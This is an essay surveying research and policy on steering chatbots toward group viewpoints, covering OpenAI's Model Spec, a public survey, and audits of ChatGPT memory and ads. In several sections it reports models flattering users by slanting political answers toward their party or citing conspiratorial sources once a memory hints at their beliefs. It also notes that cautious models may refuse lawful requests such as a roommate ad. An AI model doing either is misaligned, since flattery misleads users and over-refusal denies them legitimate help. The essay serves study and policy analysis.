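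A single sycophancy score would have missed much of this, because changes in opposite directions canceled out. The average would have shown no change in nine of the 52 preference-trained versions, although at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation in each. The one-line persona changed the models' behavior about as much as preference training did but barely improved the match with the group. A company that adds a user's demographics to the prompt may therefore cause these side effects without making the model respond much more like the user's group.

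### Newer models and other labels

Demographic labels also did little to steer reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human judges. If adding "female" to the prompt made a reward model score answers as women would, a company could train a chatbot for women without collecting their preferences. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models with the same three kinds of prompt as the OpinionQA study. The effects were tiny, and most models matched the target group better without the prompt.

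Yang also had reward models score possible continuations of a sentence. For a sentence about an Arab man, for example, one continuation calls him a pacifist and another calls him a terrorist. After steering, two of five models favored the stereotype more often, one favored it less often, and two hardly changed. Yang collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024 from models that a university could afford to run, so the results may not hold for the systems large companies use now.

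There is some evidence that stronger models respond better to a label. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested models up to GPT-5 using the World Values Survey, in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions. Instructing GPT-5 to answer as a person from China raised its alignment with Chinese respondents from 0.835 to 0.895, on the same scale that OpinionQA uses. For Germany, the score rose from 0.883 to 0.913. Writing the prompt in the country's own language improved the match further in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. Unsteered models, however, matched a few countries well and most countries poorly, with Egypt and Myanmar among the worst.

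These gains are much larger than the persona's effect in the study by Zhao and colleagues, perhaps partly because the instruction told the model to speak as the group. Nationality may also be an easier target than income, since people write far more about what Germans think than about what households earning $50,000 think. The results for small models are therefore weak evidence about what the best current models can do with a label.

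This survey also follows a pollster's rule on translation, which provides a version in any language that is the first language of at least 15 percent of a country's population. Speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in another language, and steering a model by language then uses no information about what they would have said in their own.

### Stereotyping and flattening

A model can match a group's answers to each question separately and still misrepresent how the group's opinions relate to each other. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They steered the same small model in two ways, with a persona prompt and with OpinionGPT, a set of versions fine-tuned on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman.

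For each pair of questions, the researchers checked whether groups that scored high on one also tended to score high on the other. For example, groups that put more weight on family might also put more weight on respect for authority. The researchers then correlated the pattern of these links among people with the pattern among the steered models, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no resemblance. The correlation was 0.999 between two random halves of the human data, but only 0.158 for the persona prompts and 0.09 for the fine-tuned models, even though fine-tuning had matched the answers to individual questions better.

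This is a serious failure, but it comes from one small model and from the average answers of ten overlapping groups. The result cannot show whether one simulated conservative would hold a coherent set of opinions. Williams and colleagues also had to use the groups OpinionGPT offered. One was "old people", which the rules of the source Reddit forum defined as anyone born in or before 1980.

The persona prompts also made the answers within a group too alike, often reducing them to one stereotypical response. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) had found much the same in free-form writing. The researchers recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities and asked them open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society or what they thought about immigration. In the summer of 2023,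 they asked four models the same questions, instructing them to answer from the perspective of each identity. Some participants also wrote as members of other groups, so the researchers could check whether a model sounded more like the group or more like outsiders imitating it.

For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models often sounded more like outsiders than members of those groups. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", though blind people presumably have opinions about immigration that are unrelated to their sight. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training data, because online text seldom records who wrote it. A passage containing the words "a blind person" is at least as likely to be about blind people as to be written by one.

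The models also gave less varied answers than real members of the group on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted 100 responses from GPT-4 into five categories, the responses typically fell into only three. A model learns to produce likely text, which favors the answers a typical member would give. The researchers tried raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

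A more effective remedy was to replace the label "Black man" with a name that the US census associates with Black men, such as Darnell Pierre. This often produced answers closer to what Black men wrote. Authors' names appear next to their writing far more often than their race does. Names helped less with white personas, and they cannot help with a trait they do not reveal, such as blindness.

The four models are old, and the researchers' prediction that newer ones will have the same faults is only as reliable as their explanation of the cause. But the flattening will probably persist wherever training rewards only a group's most common answer.

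### Groups found in people's answers

Researchers can avoid demographic labels by grouping people by what they say. *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) adapts a technique used to recommend films to people with similar tastes. Its "persona" is one person or a set of people who gave similar answers, whatever their age, gender or party. Two Republicans who disagree about most things would belong to different personas, and one of them might share a persona with a Democrat. Li and colleagues report that models were easier to steer toward these personas than toward the study's baselines.

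Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, describe people in words instead. Google's Gemini model reads some of a person's answers and writes a short account of the values behind them. A second model then uses this "value profile" to predict the person's other answers. The researchers measure how useful a description is by how much it improves the predictions:

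Usable information = loss without the description − loss with it

The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the answer the person chose. In all four larger datasets, the profiles kept more than 70 percent of the usable information in the raw answers. Demographic details usually added very little, even when the model had all of them.

In the datasets where people judged whether a message was hateful or toxic, knowing a person's race, age and gender barely helped predict their answers. OpinionQA was the exception, because party and ideology predict answers to political questions well. Much of the research on steering models toward groups relies on OpinionQA, so that research may have made demographic labels look more informative than they are for other purposes.

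The same researchers also sorted people into clusters by drawing 100 profiles at random, searching for the few that best predicted everyone's answers, and assigning each person to the profile that fitted best. On OpinionQA, two clusters preserved 51 percent of the usable information, and eight did about as well as giving each person their own profile. The clusters predicted answers better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

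A third approach starts from a list of values. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) lets a user or developer request values at chosen strengths, such as a lot of benevolence and a little tradition. Giving one model value profiles drawn from people's answers raised its accuracy on OpinionQA's religious groups from 44.5 to 57.4 percent. This suggests that a description of what Catholics value can be more useful to a model than the word "Catholic".

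All three approaches still involve choosing groups, but at a different stage. Kim and colleagues took their list from four academic theories of values, moral foundations, duties and rights. Seven language models then voted on which value each example text expressed, and people settled the cases where the models could not agree. Sorensen and colleagues chose the datasets, the model that wrote the profiles and the number of clusters. With two clusters, people who fit neither well must still be placed in one. The poll's questions also limit which clusters can emerge.

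Profiles have an advantage over both labels and clusters because a user can read a paragraph about her values and correct any mistakes, or write her own. If the paragraph reveals her religion or politics, the European rules on special-category data probably apply to it.

An AI's imitation of a cluster is harder to contest than its imitation of a demographic group. Catholics, for example, have bishops, newspapers and lay groups that can complain about a bad imitation, while the people in the fifth of eight clusters do not know they have been grouped together and have nobody to speak for them.

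## OpenAI's rules on customization and its survey of the public

A poll's questions limit which groups a researcher can study, but a ChatGPT user can name any group. Whether the model speaks for that group or writes a message aimed at it depends on rules that OpenAI writes and trains its models to follow. In 2025 the company surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and compared their preferences with its rules.

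### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), its first explanation of who it thought should make these decisions, less than three months after releasing ChatGPT. Users had been sharing answers that they considered politically biased or offensive, and the company conceded that many of the complaints were valid. It explained that human reviewers rate a model's possible answers during training, under guidelines that tell them not to favor any political group, and it described any bias that still emerged as a bug.

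OpenAI's plan had three parts. It would improve the default behavior so that as many people as possible would feel that ChatGPT respected their values without having to change anything. It would let each user customize ChatGPT "up to limits defined by society". And it would give the public some influence over both the default and the limits.

OpenAI accepted that customization would produce answers that other people, including its own staff, strongly disagreed with. But it warned that too much customization could help malicious users and create "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". So there had to be limits, and OpenAI wrote that trying to set them all by itself would break its charter's promise to avoid an "undue concentration of power".

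Apart from legislation, society has no procedure for deciding what a chatbot may say, so someone has to set the "limits defined by society" on its behalf. In early 2023, OpenAI's own staff were writing those limits. By then the company had invited outsiders to look for faults in its models and had begun collecting opinions on AI in education. It described its other efforts to consult the public as early pilots.

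### Five levels of authority

OpenAI published the first version of those limits, the Model Spec, in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gave the general public two weeks to comment on it. Later versions give every rule, and every instruction that reaches the model, a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27 of that year has five levels. (It calls deployers "developers".)

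| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody | No hateful content about protected groups |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages to the model | Only OpenAI | No erotica, except in contexts such as art or science |
| Developer | The deployer, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; deployers can also change the defaults | A school's instruction to teach from a Catholic viewpoint |
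| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and the deployer; users can also change the defaults explicitly | Objectivity |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Deployers and users, even by implication | No swearing |

The difference between the bottom two levels matters most for group viewpoints. A request to talk like a realistic pirate implies swearing, so the model may drop the guideline against it. But according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default such as objectivity, because a model's stance on facts "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

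If a user asks ChatGPT to explain the abortion debate without requesting a viewpoint, the model should be objective by default. If she adds "as a Catholic would", that is an explicit instruction, and the model can argue the Catholic case. If she only mentions that she has just come home from Mass, the model might adjust its tone or examples, but it should not start arguing against abortion.

OpenAI kept this distinction when it revised the Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America reports that users and deployers can still ask for a perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. This keeps users aware of the steering, but it may be hard to apply because, under the same revision, the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. For example, a model that knows a user is Catholic has to use that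 fact to help her without using it to guess her opinions.

A deployer has more power than a user. If a Catholic school tells its tutoring chatbot to answer only from a Catholic viewpoint, a student who asks for the atheist's case may not get it, because the school's instruction has higher authority than the student's request. OpenAI gives deployers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. Competition may well restrain an online shop, but it is less likely to restrain a school, because students rarely choose the school's software.

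Deployers can also let users change the style of answers but not their substance. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop passes a customer's preferences to its chatbot and tells it to adapt only its style. The customer has written that the chatbot should thank him for shopping there and give him any shipping discount he asks for. The correct reply thanks him but refuses free shipping. Similarly, the school could let students choose a friendly or formal tutor but decide the tutor's viewpoint itself.

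### Why the personality menu contains only styles

OpenAI makes a stricter promise that "customization, personalization, and localization" in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override any principle above the guideline level, although local versions may depart from this to comply with the law.

The promise makes more sense as a limit on what OpenAI itself does to ChatGPT, through its menus, its use of stored information and its local versions, than as a limit on what users can ask for. If it applied to everything a user typed, nobody could ask for a Catholic viewpoint, because objectivity is a user-level principle and so ranks above the guideline level. OpenAI can't mean that, since the same document lets users override user-level defaults. The company's 2026 explanation also supports reading the promise as a limit on OpenAI, because it describes a commitment never to intentionally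 compromise objectivity through the company's own system messages in ChatGPT.

On this reading, OpenAI can add little to the personality menu beyond its seven current styles. "Cynical" comes closest to an outlook on life, but a cynical answer about abortion can still give both sides. None of the seven is an identity such as "Catholic" or a value such as "equality".

If OpenAI offered a "Catholic" button, the user would choose the viewpoint, but OpenAI would have written the button and the instructions behind it. The Spec does not make clear whether clicking it would count as an explicit instruction from the user or as customization by the company. Typing the word avoids this problem. The ruling against the Roommates.com menu gives companies another reason to let users type the group's name themselves.

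OpenAI encourages deployers to follow the promise but does not require it, reasoning that it may not make sense in every case. A school that wants a Catholic tutor, for example, might have no use for a chatbot that had to be neutral about Catholicism. OpenAI adds that people who want a more transparent product can always use ChatGPT. This helps only those who suspect they need it, and students usually cannot see the instructions their school has given the tutor.

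### Groups and viewpoints that the rules exclude

Deployers have to accept the root-level rules, some of which limit the viewpoints anyone can steer the model toward. Sorensen and colleagues, who defined steerable pluralism, left open who should set the acceptable range of attributes, but OpenAI sets it for products built on its models.

One rule bars the model from supporting extremist agendas that promote violence. The model can explain factually what the Islamic State is but should not write a pamphlet persuading young people to join, even with a disclaimer. Another rule bars content that demeans people for traits such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, but it should write a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people is harmful, because that criticizes a practice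 and not a religion.

These rules also cover requests like those Roommates.com's users made in the comment box. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an ad for a roommate in Brooklyn and adds "No white people". The model should write the ad but leave out the racial exclusion, which OpenAI calls discriminatory. In another example, the user adds "No parents", and the model should include that condition.

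OpenAI's answer about parents is consistent with the 2012 Roommates.com ruling, which did not deal with race. The two examples don't show what the model should do with an ad like the one on the church bulletin board for a "female christian roommate". Gender and religion are on OpenAI's list of protected traits, so a cautious model might refuse an ad that the law permits.

A model could also make the opposite mistake by helping a landlord write "No parents" in an ad for a whole apartment, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. The Spec has a system-level rule about complying with the law, but to apply it here, the model would have to distinguish this landlord from someone looking for a roommate.

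### Political messages aimed at a group

OpenAI's rule on political targeting is stricter than its rule on viewpoints. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists the targeting rule among the "platform-level" rules of the February 2025 Model Spec, then the highest level. In the October 2025 version the rule is root-level, so neither users nor deployers can switch it off.

The October 2025 text bars content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". Although "manipulate" suggests trickery, in practice the rule seems to cover most attempts to persuade a demographic group about politics, including honest ones. One of OpenAI's examples is an ad that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party, but another is a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, which could be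 completely honest.

Under this rule, a user can get the Catholic case against abortion, because she is asking the model to speak as Catholics. She can presumably also get a neutral explanation of the debate for Catholic readers, since it isn't meant to change their minds. She probably cannot get a letter meant to persuade Catholics to vote for an abortion ban. But OpenAI allows persuasion aimed at a broad audience, such as a speech for a candidate, so she could still target Catholics by asking for a general letter and sending it only to Catholic households, though the letter would not be tailored to them.

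She might also write the letter herself. The Spec lets the model translate or correct some restricted material that a user supplies, as long as it adds nothing new that the rules forbid, and this exception appears to cover the section on political targeting. The model could therefore correct her grammar, but it could not help a campaigner who needs it to find the arguments.

OpenAI applies the rule even when someone asks to be persuaded. In its example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should decline to tailor its persuasion to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be their target. Like the EU's ban on ads based on sensitive profiling, this rule has no exception for consent.

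OpenAI's recommended reply shows how hard it is to draw this line. The model offers general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to the man's interests, introducing some of that information with "As a parent with young daughters". It has chosen some of its material because of who he is, even though it has not written arguments especially for him, and the choice of material is a large part of persuasion.

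OpenAI says it is being cautious because its models are becoming more persuasive. A good reason for caution is that a campaign that can easily write a different message for every group can make promises to one group that the others never see. But the rule mainly disadvantages people with few resources. A parish group that wants to address its own members will find the tool less useful, while a well-funded campaign can hire writers or use a model from a company without such a rule. OpenAI's separate usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, so many large campaigns would be breaking its terms anyway.

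The ban probably survived the October 2026 revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the company's "red-line principles" unchanged and the levels of authority fundamentally the same. One of the principles commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion [or] manipulation". Newsroom America and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describe the main changes and mention none to the political rule.

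### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully obey its written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an outside audit of 16 models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules 79 percent of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models tended to be more reliable at presenting varied political opinions than at refusing to help with targeting.

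GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones probably follow OpenAI's rules more closely. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own tests and reported that compliance had improved from model to model. It acknowledged that a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by rules written after their release.

In the outside audit, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent, slightly better than GPT-4.1. But the auditors judged Claude by Anthropic's rules, so its higher score could mean that it followed its rules more closely or that those rules were easier to follow.

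Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's document, which the company calls a constitution, puts more emphasis on the model's character. He thinks the October 2026 revision widened this difference. Users can predict from OpenAI's ban that the model will refuse a letter aimed at young Black men, but the same ban may block a harmless parish newsletter. A model that relies on judgment could tell these apart, but users would find it harder to predict its behavior or prove that it has treated two groups differently. More companies are publishing such documents, and Constantin notes that Microsoft released its own in September 2026.

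### A thousand people rank the answers

OpenAI's largest attempt to keep its 2023 promise of public input was a survey it published in August 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) begins by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of fewer than 40 for each of the other countries. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they all had to be able to read English. The sample was diverse but far too small to show what Kenyan Catholics, for example, want from a chatbot.

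OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Each request came with four possible answers. OpenAI generated three to represent different opinions about how to respond, and its GPT-4o model wrote the fourth. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked the four answers and explained their ranking. They also scored a list of criteria for a good answer and added their own.

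To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers by applying the rules. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time.

How strongly the 80 percent figure supports the Spec depends on how agreement was counted. A ranking of four answers shows which answer the person prefers in each of six pairs. OpenAI refers to "pairwise preferences" when discussing the study's limits, so it probably counted agreement by pair. If so, someone who ranked the answers at random would agree with the model on three of the six pairs on average, and 80 percent agreement means slightly less than five.

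OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data about what people prefer, and acknowledges that this probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Where the Spec was vague, the ranker may have chosen the answer that people tend to like, and participants would then have agreed with it for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without reading the Spec would help show how large this effect was.

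OpenAI's example of a vague rule is "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." This is close to a promise of steerable pluralism, but the company admits that people could interpret it in many ways and so rank the answers differently. The survey therefore gives little information about whether the public accepts the rule that matters most to someone who wants a particular group's viewpoint.

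Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about what a chatbot should be willing to produce, particularly political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's strictest rules cover two of these subjects, politics and sex.

### What happened to the disagreements

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. The researcher noticed, for example, that people wanted ChatGPT to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But reading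 every response would be impractical with many more participants.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". It also wrote that proposals to change higher-level rules were less likely to succeed. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults, which users can often change, and the least over the limits that nobody can override.

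Among the proposals it did not adopt, OpenAI singled out two areas that raised practical difficulties. Tailored political content was probably one of them, because political content was among the main sources of disagreement and OpenAI mentions large-scale, targeted political persuasion as a risk that the survey could not take into account. The version of the Spec published two months later still had the ban on such content at the root level, although OpenAI wrote that it was looking for ways to allow more political content.

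OpenAI's reason for caution is fair. A participant who sees one persuasive letter to one neighbor can judge whether the letter seems acceptable, but not what would happen if someone sent a different letter to each of a million voters. But by the same reasoning, the survey could hardly have changed the rule, whatever participants preferred. To find out whether the public supports the ban, OpenAI would have to describe the risk to people, let them discuss it, and then ask about the rule itself.

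### Who kept the final decision

The most obvious criticism of the survey is that OpenAI controlled every stage. The company selected the requests, generated the answers, built the ranker, drafted the changes and decided which ones to adopt. Participants could write their own criteria but could not add a new subject or overrule the company.

OpenAI concedes much of this. It says that its choice of requests shaped the feedback, and that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate because people find it hard to understand. It also did not ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. The normal procedure for changing the Spec is internal as well. According to OpenAI's 2026 account, any employee can propose a change, and staff from different parts of the company approve the final text. This differs greatly from the company's belief in 2023 that many decisions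 about defaults and limits "should be made collectively".

A binding vote might not have been better. Nobody elected the 1,000 participants, and a majority could vote to remove a rule that protects a small minority from hateful content. OpenAI also published the survey data so that outsiders can analyze the disagreements themselves. It could have given participants more say while keeping the final decision, for example by letting them choose some of the subjects and asking them to approve the wording of the changes.

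The survey limited what people could talk about, but it reached people who would not have answered an open invitation to comment. When OpenAI issued such an invitation for the first Spec in 2024, people could raise any subject, but those who responded within two weeks were presumably mostly people who already followed AI policy. Constantin reports that the company is again asking members of the public where they disagree, this time with the October 2026 version.

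The survey also did not consult groups as groups. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, so an opinion held by nearly all the Muslims in the sample but by few others could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI left disagreement among participants for future research and wrote that for some subjects "no single default will satisfy everyone".

### Several defaults instead of one

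OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, "each reflecting different perspectives and value systems". Users would then start with a model closer to their own values, without having to explain them in every conversation. This could help people who do not know they can ask for another viewpoint, or who tire of asking.

Someone would also have to decide how many value systems there are and describe each one. If OpenAI did this from survey data, some people would fit none of the defaults well, which is also a problem for researchers who sort people into clusters. OpenAI would also have to decide how users get their default. Users could choose from a list, which would give ChatGPT a menu of values as well as styles, or the system could choose for them by guessing what they believe.

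Several defaults might be easier to reconcile with OpenAI's promise of objectivity if they differed in matters other than opinion. For example, one default could be more reserved about sex and another more willing to criticize the user's plans, while both gave the same account of the abortion debate. But many people who feel that ChatGPT doesn't share their values are probably unhappy about the subjects on which OpenAI wants the model to be neutral.

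In October 2026 OpenAI instead organized a single Spec around five values of its own: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz observes that few people would object to any of these, but they often conflict. Groups are more likely to disagree about how to resolve the conflicts than about the values. For example, a religious parent and a secular civil-liberties lawyer may both care about human agency and preventing harm, but want ChatGPT to give different answers to a 17-year-old who asks about leaving the family's church.

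## Groups the system infers: ChatGPT's memory and advertising in chatbots

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT may use what it remembers about a user but should not guess which political opinions she wants to hear. Researchers at Princeton University tested this just before the US midterm elections of November 2026 by asking the same questions in people's own accounts with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned very slightly toward each user's own party, although ChatGPT has no menu for choosing a party. OpenAI and Meta also use people's conversations with their chatbots to choose which ads to show them.

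### What ChatGPT stores

Suppose ChatGPT has saved notes that a user teaches at a parochial school and sings in a church choir. Even though nobody has put her in a group, the notes could change its answer about abortion in much the same way as the word "Catholic" would, because the model's training data contain patterns linking such facts to opinions.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their data under the GDPR and donated it. Only 4 percent of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few.

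OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts, such as a user's race, religion or health, unless the user asks. Yet 7 percent of the memories contained special-category data, most often about health, and 54 percent of participants had at least one such memory. Users had requested only 84 memories of any kind, so their requests cannot explain all of the about 144 memories that contained this data. The counts are approximate because an AI model did the labeling, and it agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time on average.

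Most memories stayed close to what users had written. An AI judge rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. If ChatGPT treats someone as a Republican, it probably makes that guess when it uses its notes to write an answer, so the user will find no "Republican" entry to delete.

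### The Princeton audit

Earlier audits usually sent questions to a model through a programming interface, which leaves out the memory and hidden instructions that ChatGPT adds. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the experiment, which ran from October 31 to November 3.

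Participants first answered a survey about their party, ideology and voting plans. The researchers did not share these answers with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent political questions through each participant's ChatGPT account. Some were factual, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Others were requests for voting advice, for example on behalf of a Texan who cared most about the cost of living. The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

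Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the political slant of each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). The researchers did not tell the judges which answers had used memory. The judges may have a political lean, but it would affect answers both with and without memory, so it should have little effect on the comparison.

ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so some difference between any two answers is chance. The repeated questions let the researchers subtract it:

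Effect of memory = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers without memory

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. If two answers without memory typically scored a hypothetical half a point apart, turning memory on for one would widen the gap to about 0.6 points.

This measure has no direction, so the researchers also checked which way the answers moved and found an average shift of 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. The statistical evidence for this shift is weaker than for the overall difference (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001).

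The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP attributes the slant to what the answers emphasized. For example, an answer about tariffs might begin with higher prices if the user is a Democrat and with new factories if the user is a Republican, even though every sentence in both answers is true.

Some of this may be ordinary helpfulness. If ChatGPT remembers that a user grows soybeans, an answer about tariffs should probably discuss soybean exports, and a judge might score that answer as critical of the administration. The model would have adapted to her occupation without guessing her party. The published results do not distinguish this from an attempt to please her, which OpenAI's rules forbid. In either case, OpenAI decided what memory stores and when the model reads it, though it never wrote a "Democrat" option.

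CITP calls the analysis preliminary and warns that its numbers may change. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), an article on the journalism site Nieman Lab, quotes the version published on November 9, which reported that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. On November 18 CITP reported no substantial differences in sources or tone. The 160 participants may also not be typical users, since they were willing to let researchers put questions through their accounts.

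The audit could also understate personalization. Even with memory off, the model often has access to a user's full name and approximate location, so the answers CITP used for comparison were not completely impersonal.

### Does a tenth of a point matter?

A shift this small could matter because so many people use ChatGPT. In October, OpenAI reported in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week. Surveys cited by CITP found that between 8 and 40 percent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asked.

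But the shift goes in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so its effects on the vote would largely cancel out. A shift of the same size toward one party for every user would be a greater threat to a fair election. The more plausible harm is that each side becomes a little surer of what it already believes. People also choose newspapers and television channels that share their politics, and these are often far more slanted. But a Fox News viewer knows what she has chosen, while a ChatGPT user could easily assume that her neighbor would get the same answer.

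The average also doesn't show how the slant is distributed. Every answer might have moved by a tenth of a point, which hardly anyone would notice, or one answer in ten might have moved by a full point. The second possibility would be more worrying, particularly if the larger shifts were concentrated among people who had told ChatGPT the most about themselves. CITP measured only the answers, so its results don't show that anybody changed their mind. Other experiments have tested whether tailored messages persuade people.

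### One sentence of memory

Real accounts contain so many memories that it is hard to tell which one changed an answer. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, avoided this problem by giving models a single invented memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the midterms, choosing sources from the same ten search results each time. Hagar ran 3,000 trials and recorded the political lean of the first three sources cited:

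Balance = (right-leaning sources − left-leaning sources) / sources counted

The Republican memory moved the balance 0.125 to the right. Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one moves an answer's balance by about 0.67, so the shift equals making that swap in about one answer in five. The Democratic memory moved the balance 0.035 to the left, which could be chance. The models already favored left-leaning sources without any memory, so they may have had less room to move that way.

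Hagar also tested whether the models would infer a user's politics from their job. College professors in the US are mostly Democrats, and real estate brokers are disproportionately Republican. Neither job had a significant effect, and if anything, the broker memory moved the balance slightly to the left. This is reassuring because it suggests that one weak clue is not enough to steer a model toward a party. But a real account may contain dozens of clues, and the experiment did not test clues in combination.

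More troublingly, a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election raised the share of answers citing an article with a false or conspiratorial claim by 6.3 percentage points on average. Nearly all of the increase came from two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54 percent of answers with this memory, compared with 24 percent without it, while OpenAI's models never cited them. A model can cite an article without endorsing it, and someone researching a theory might want to see the articles that promote it. But the memory combined the distrust with the theory, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

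Hagar found changes in sources, whereas CITP found no substantial ones, and differences between the experiments could explain this. Hagar placed one relevant fact directly before the question, in a research system without ChatGPT's own instructions, while CITP's participants had whatever memories their ordinary use had produced. Hagar's results show that a memory can change the sources, but CITP's are better evidence of what happens to actual users.

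### From conversation to advertisement

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used what people write or say to its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who discusses hiking can expect more ads and groups about hiking, according to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*. Meta's system finds the hikers, so an advertiser does not have to select that group from a menu.

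The privacy group EPIC asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend Meta's use of chatbot conversations for advertising. It argued that chats are much more sensitive than ordinary behavioral data because they can reveal relationships, mental health concerns and political views. It also objected that Meta introduced its generative AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose this use until October 2025. People who confided in the chatbot during those two years could not have known that Meta would later use such conversations for advertising.

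OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. The system chooses ads using the current conversation, the ad's content, and the advertiser's hints and targeting choices. If the user has ad personalization on, it can also use past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads. OpenAI says that ads never influence answers and that advertisers cannot see anyone's chats or memories.

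Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports that the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can also upload their own lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to users. Advertisers can aim ads at a list only if it has at least 25,000 matched users, and can use smaller lists only to exclude people.

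OpenAI had promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" in its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. The 25,000 minimum makes it hard to single out one person, but it does little to stop targeting by group. A Catholic magazine with enough subscribers could upload its mailing list and reach a largely Catholic audience without a "Catholic" option. Facebook's custom audiences worked in much the same way and remained available after Facebook removed sensitive categories.

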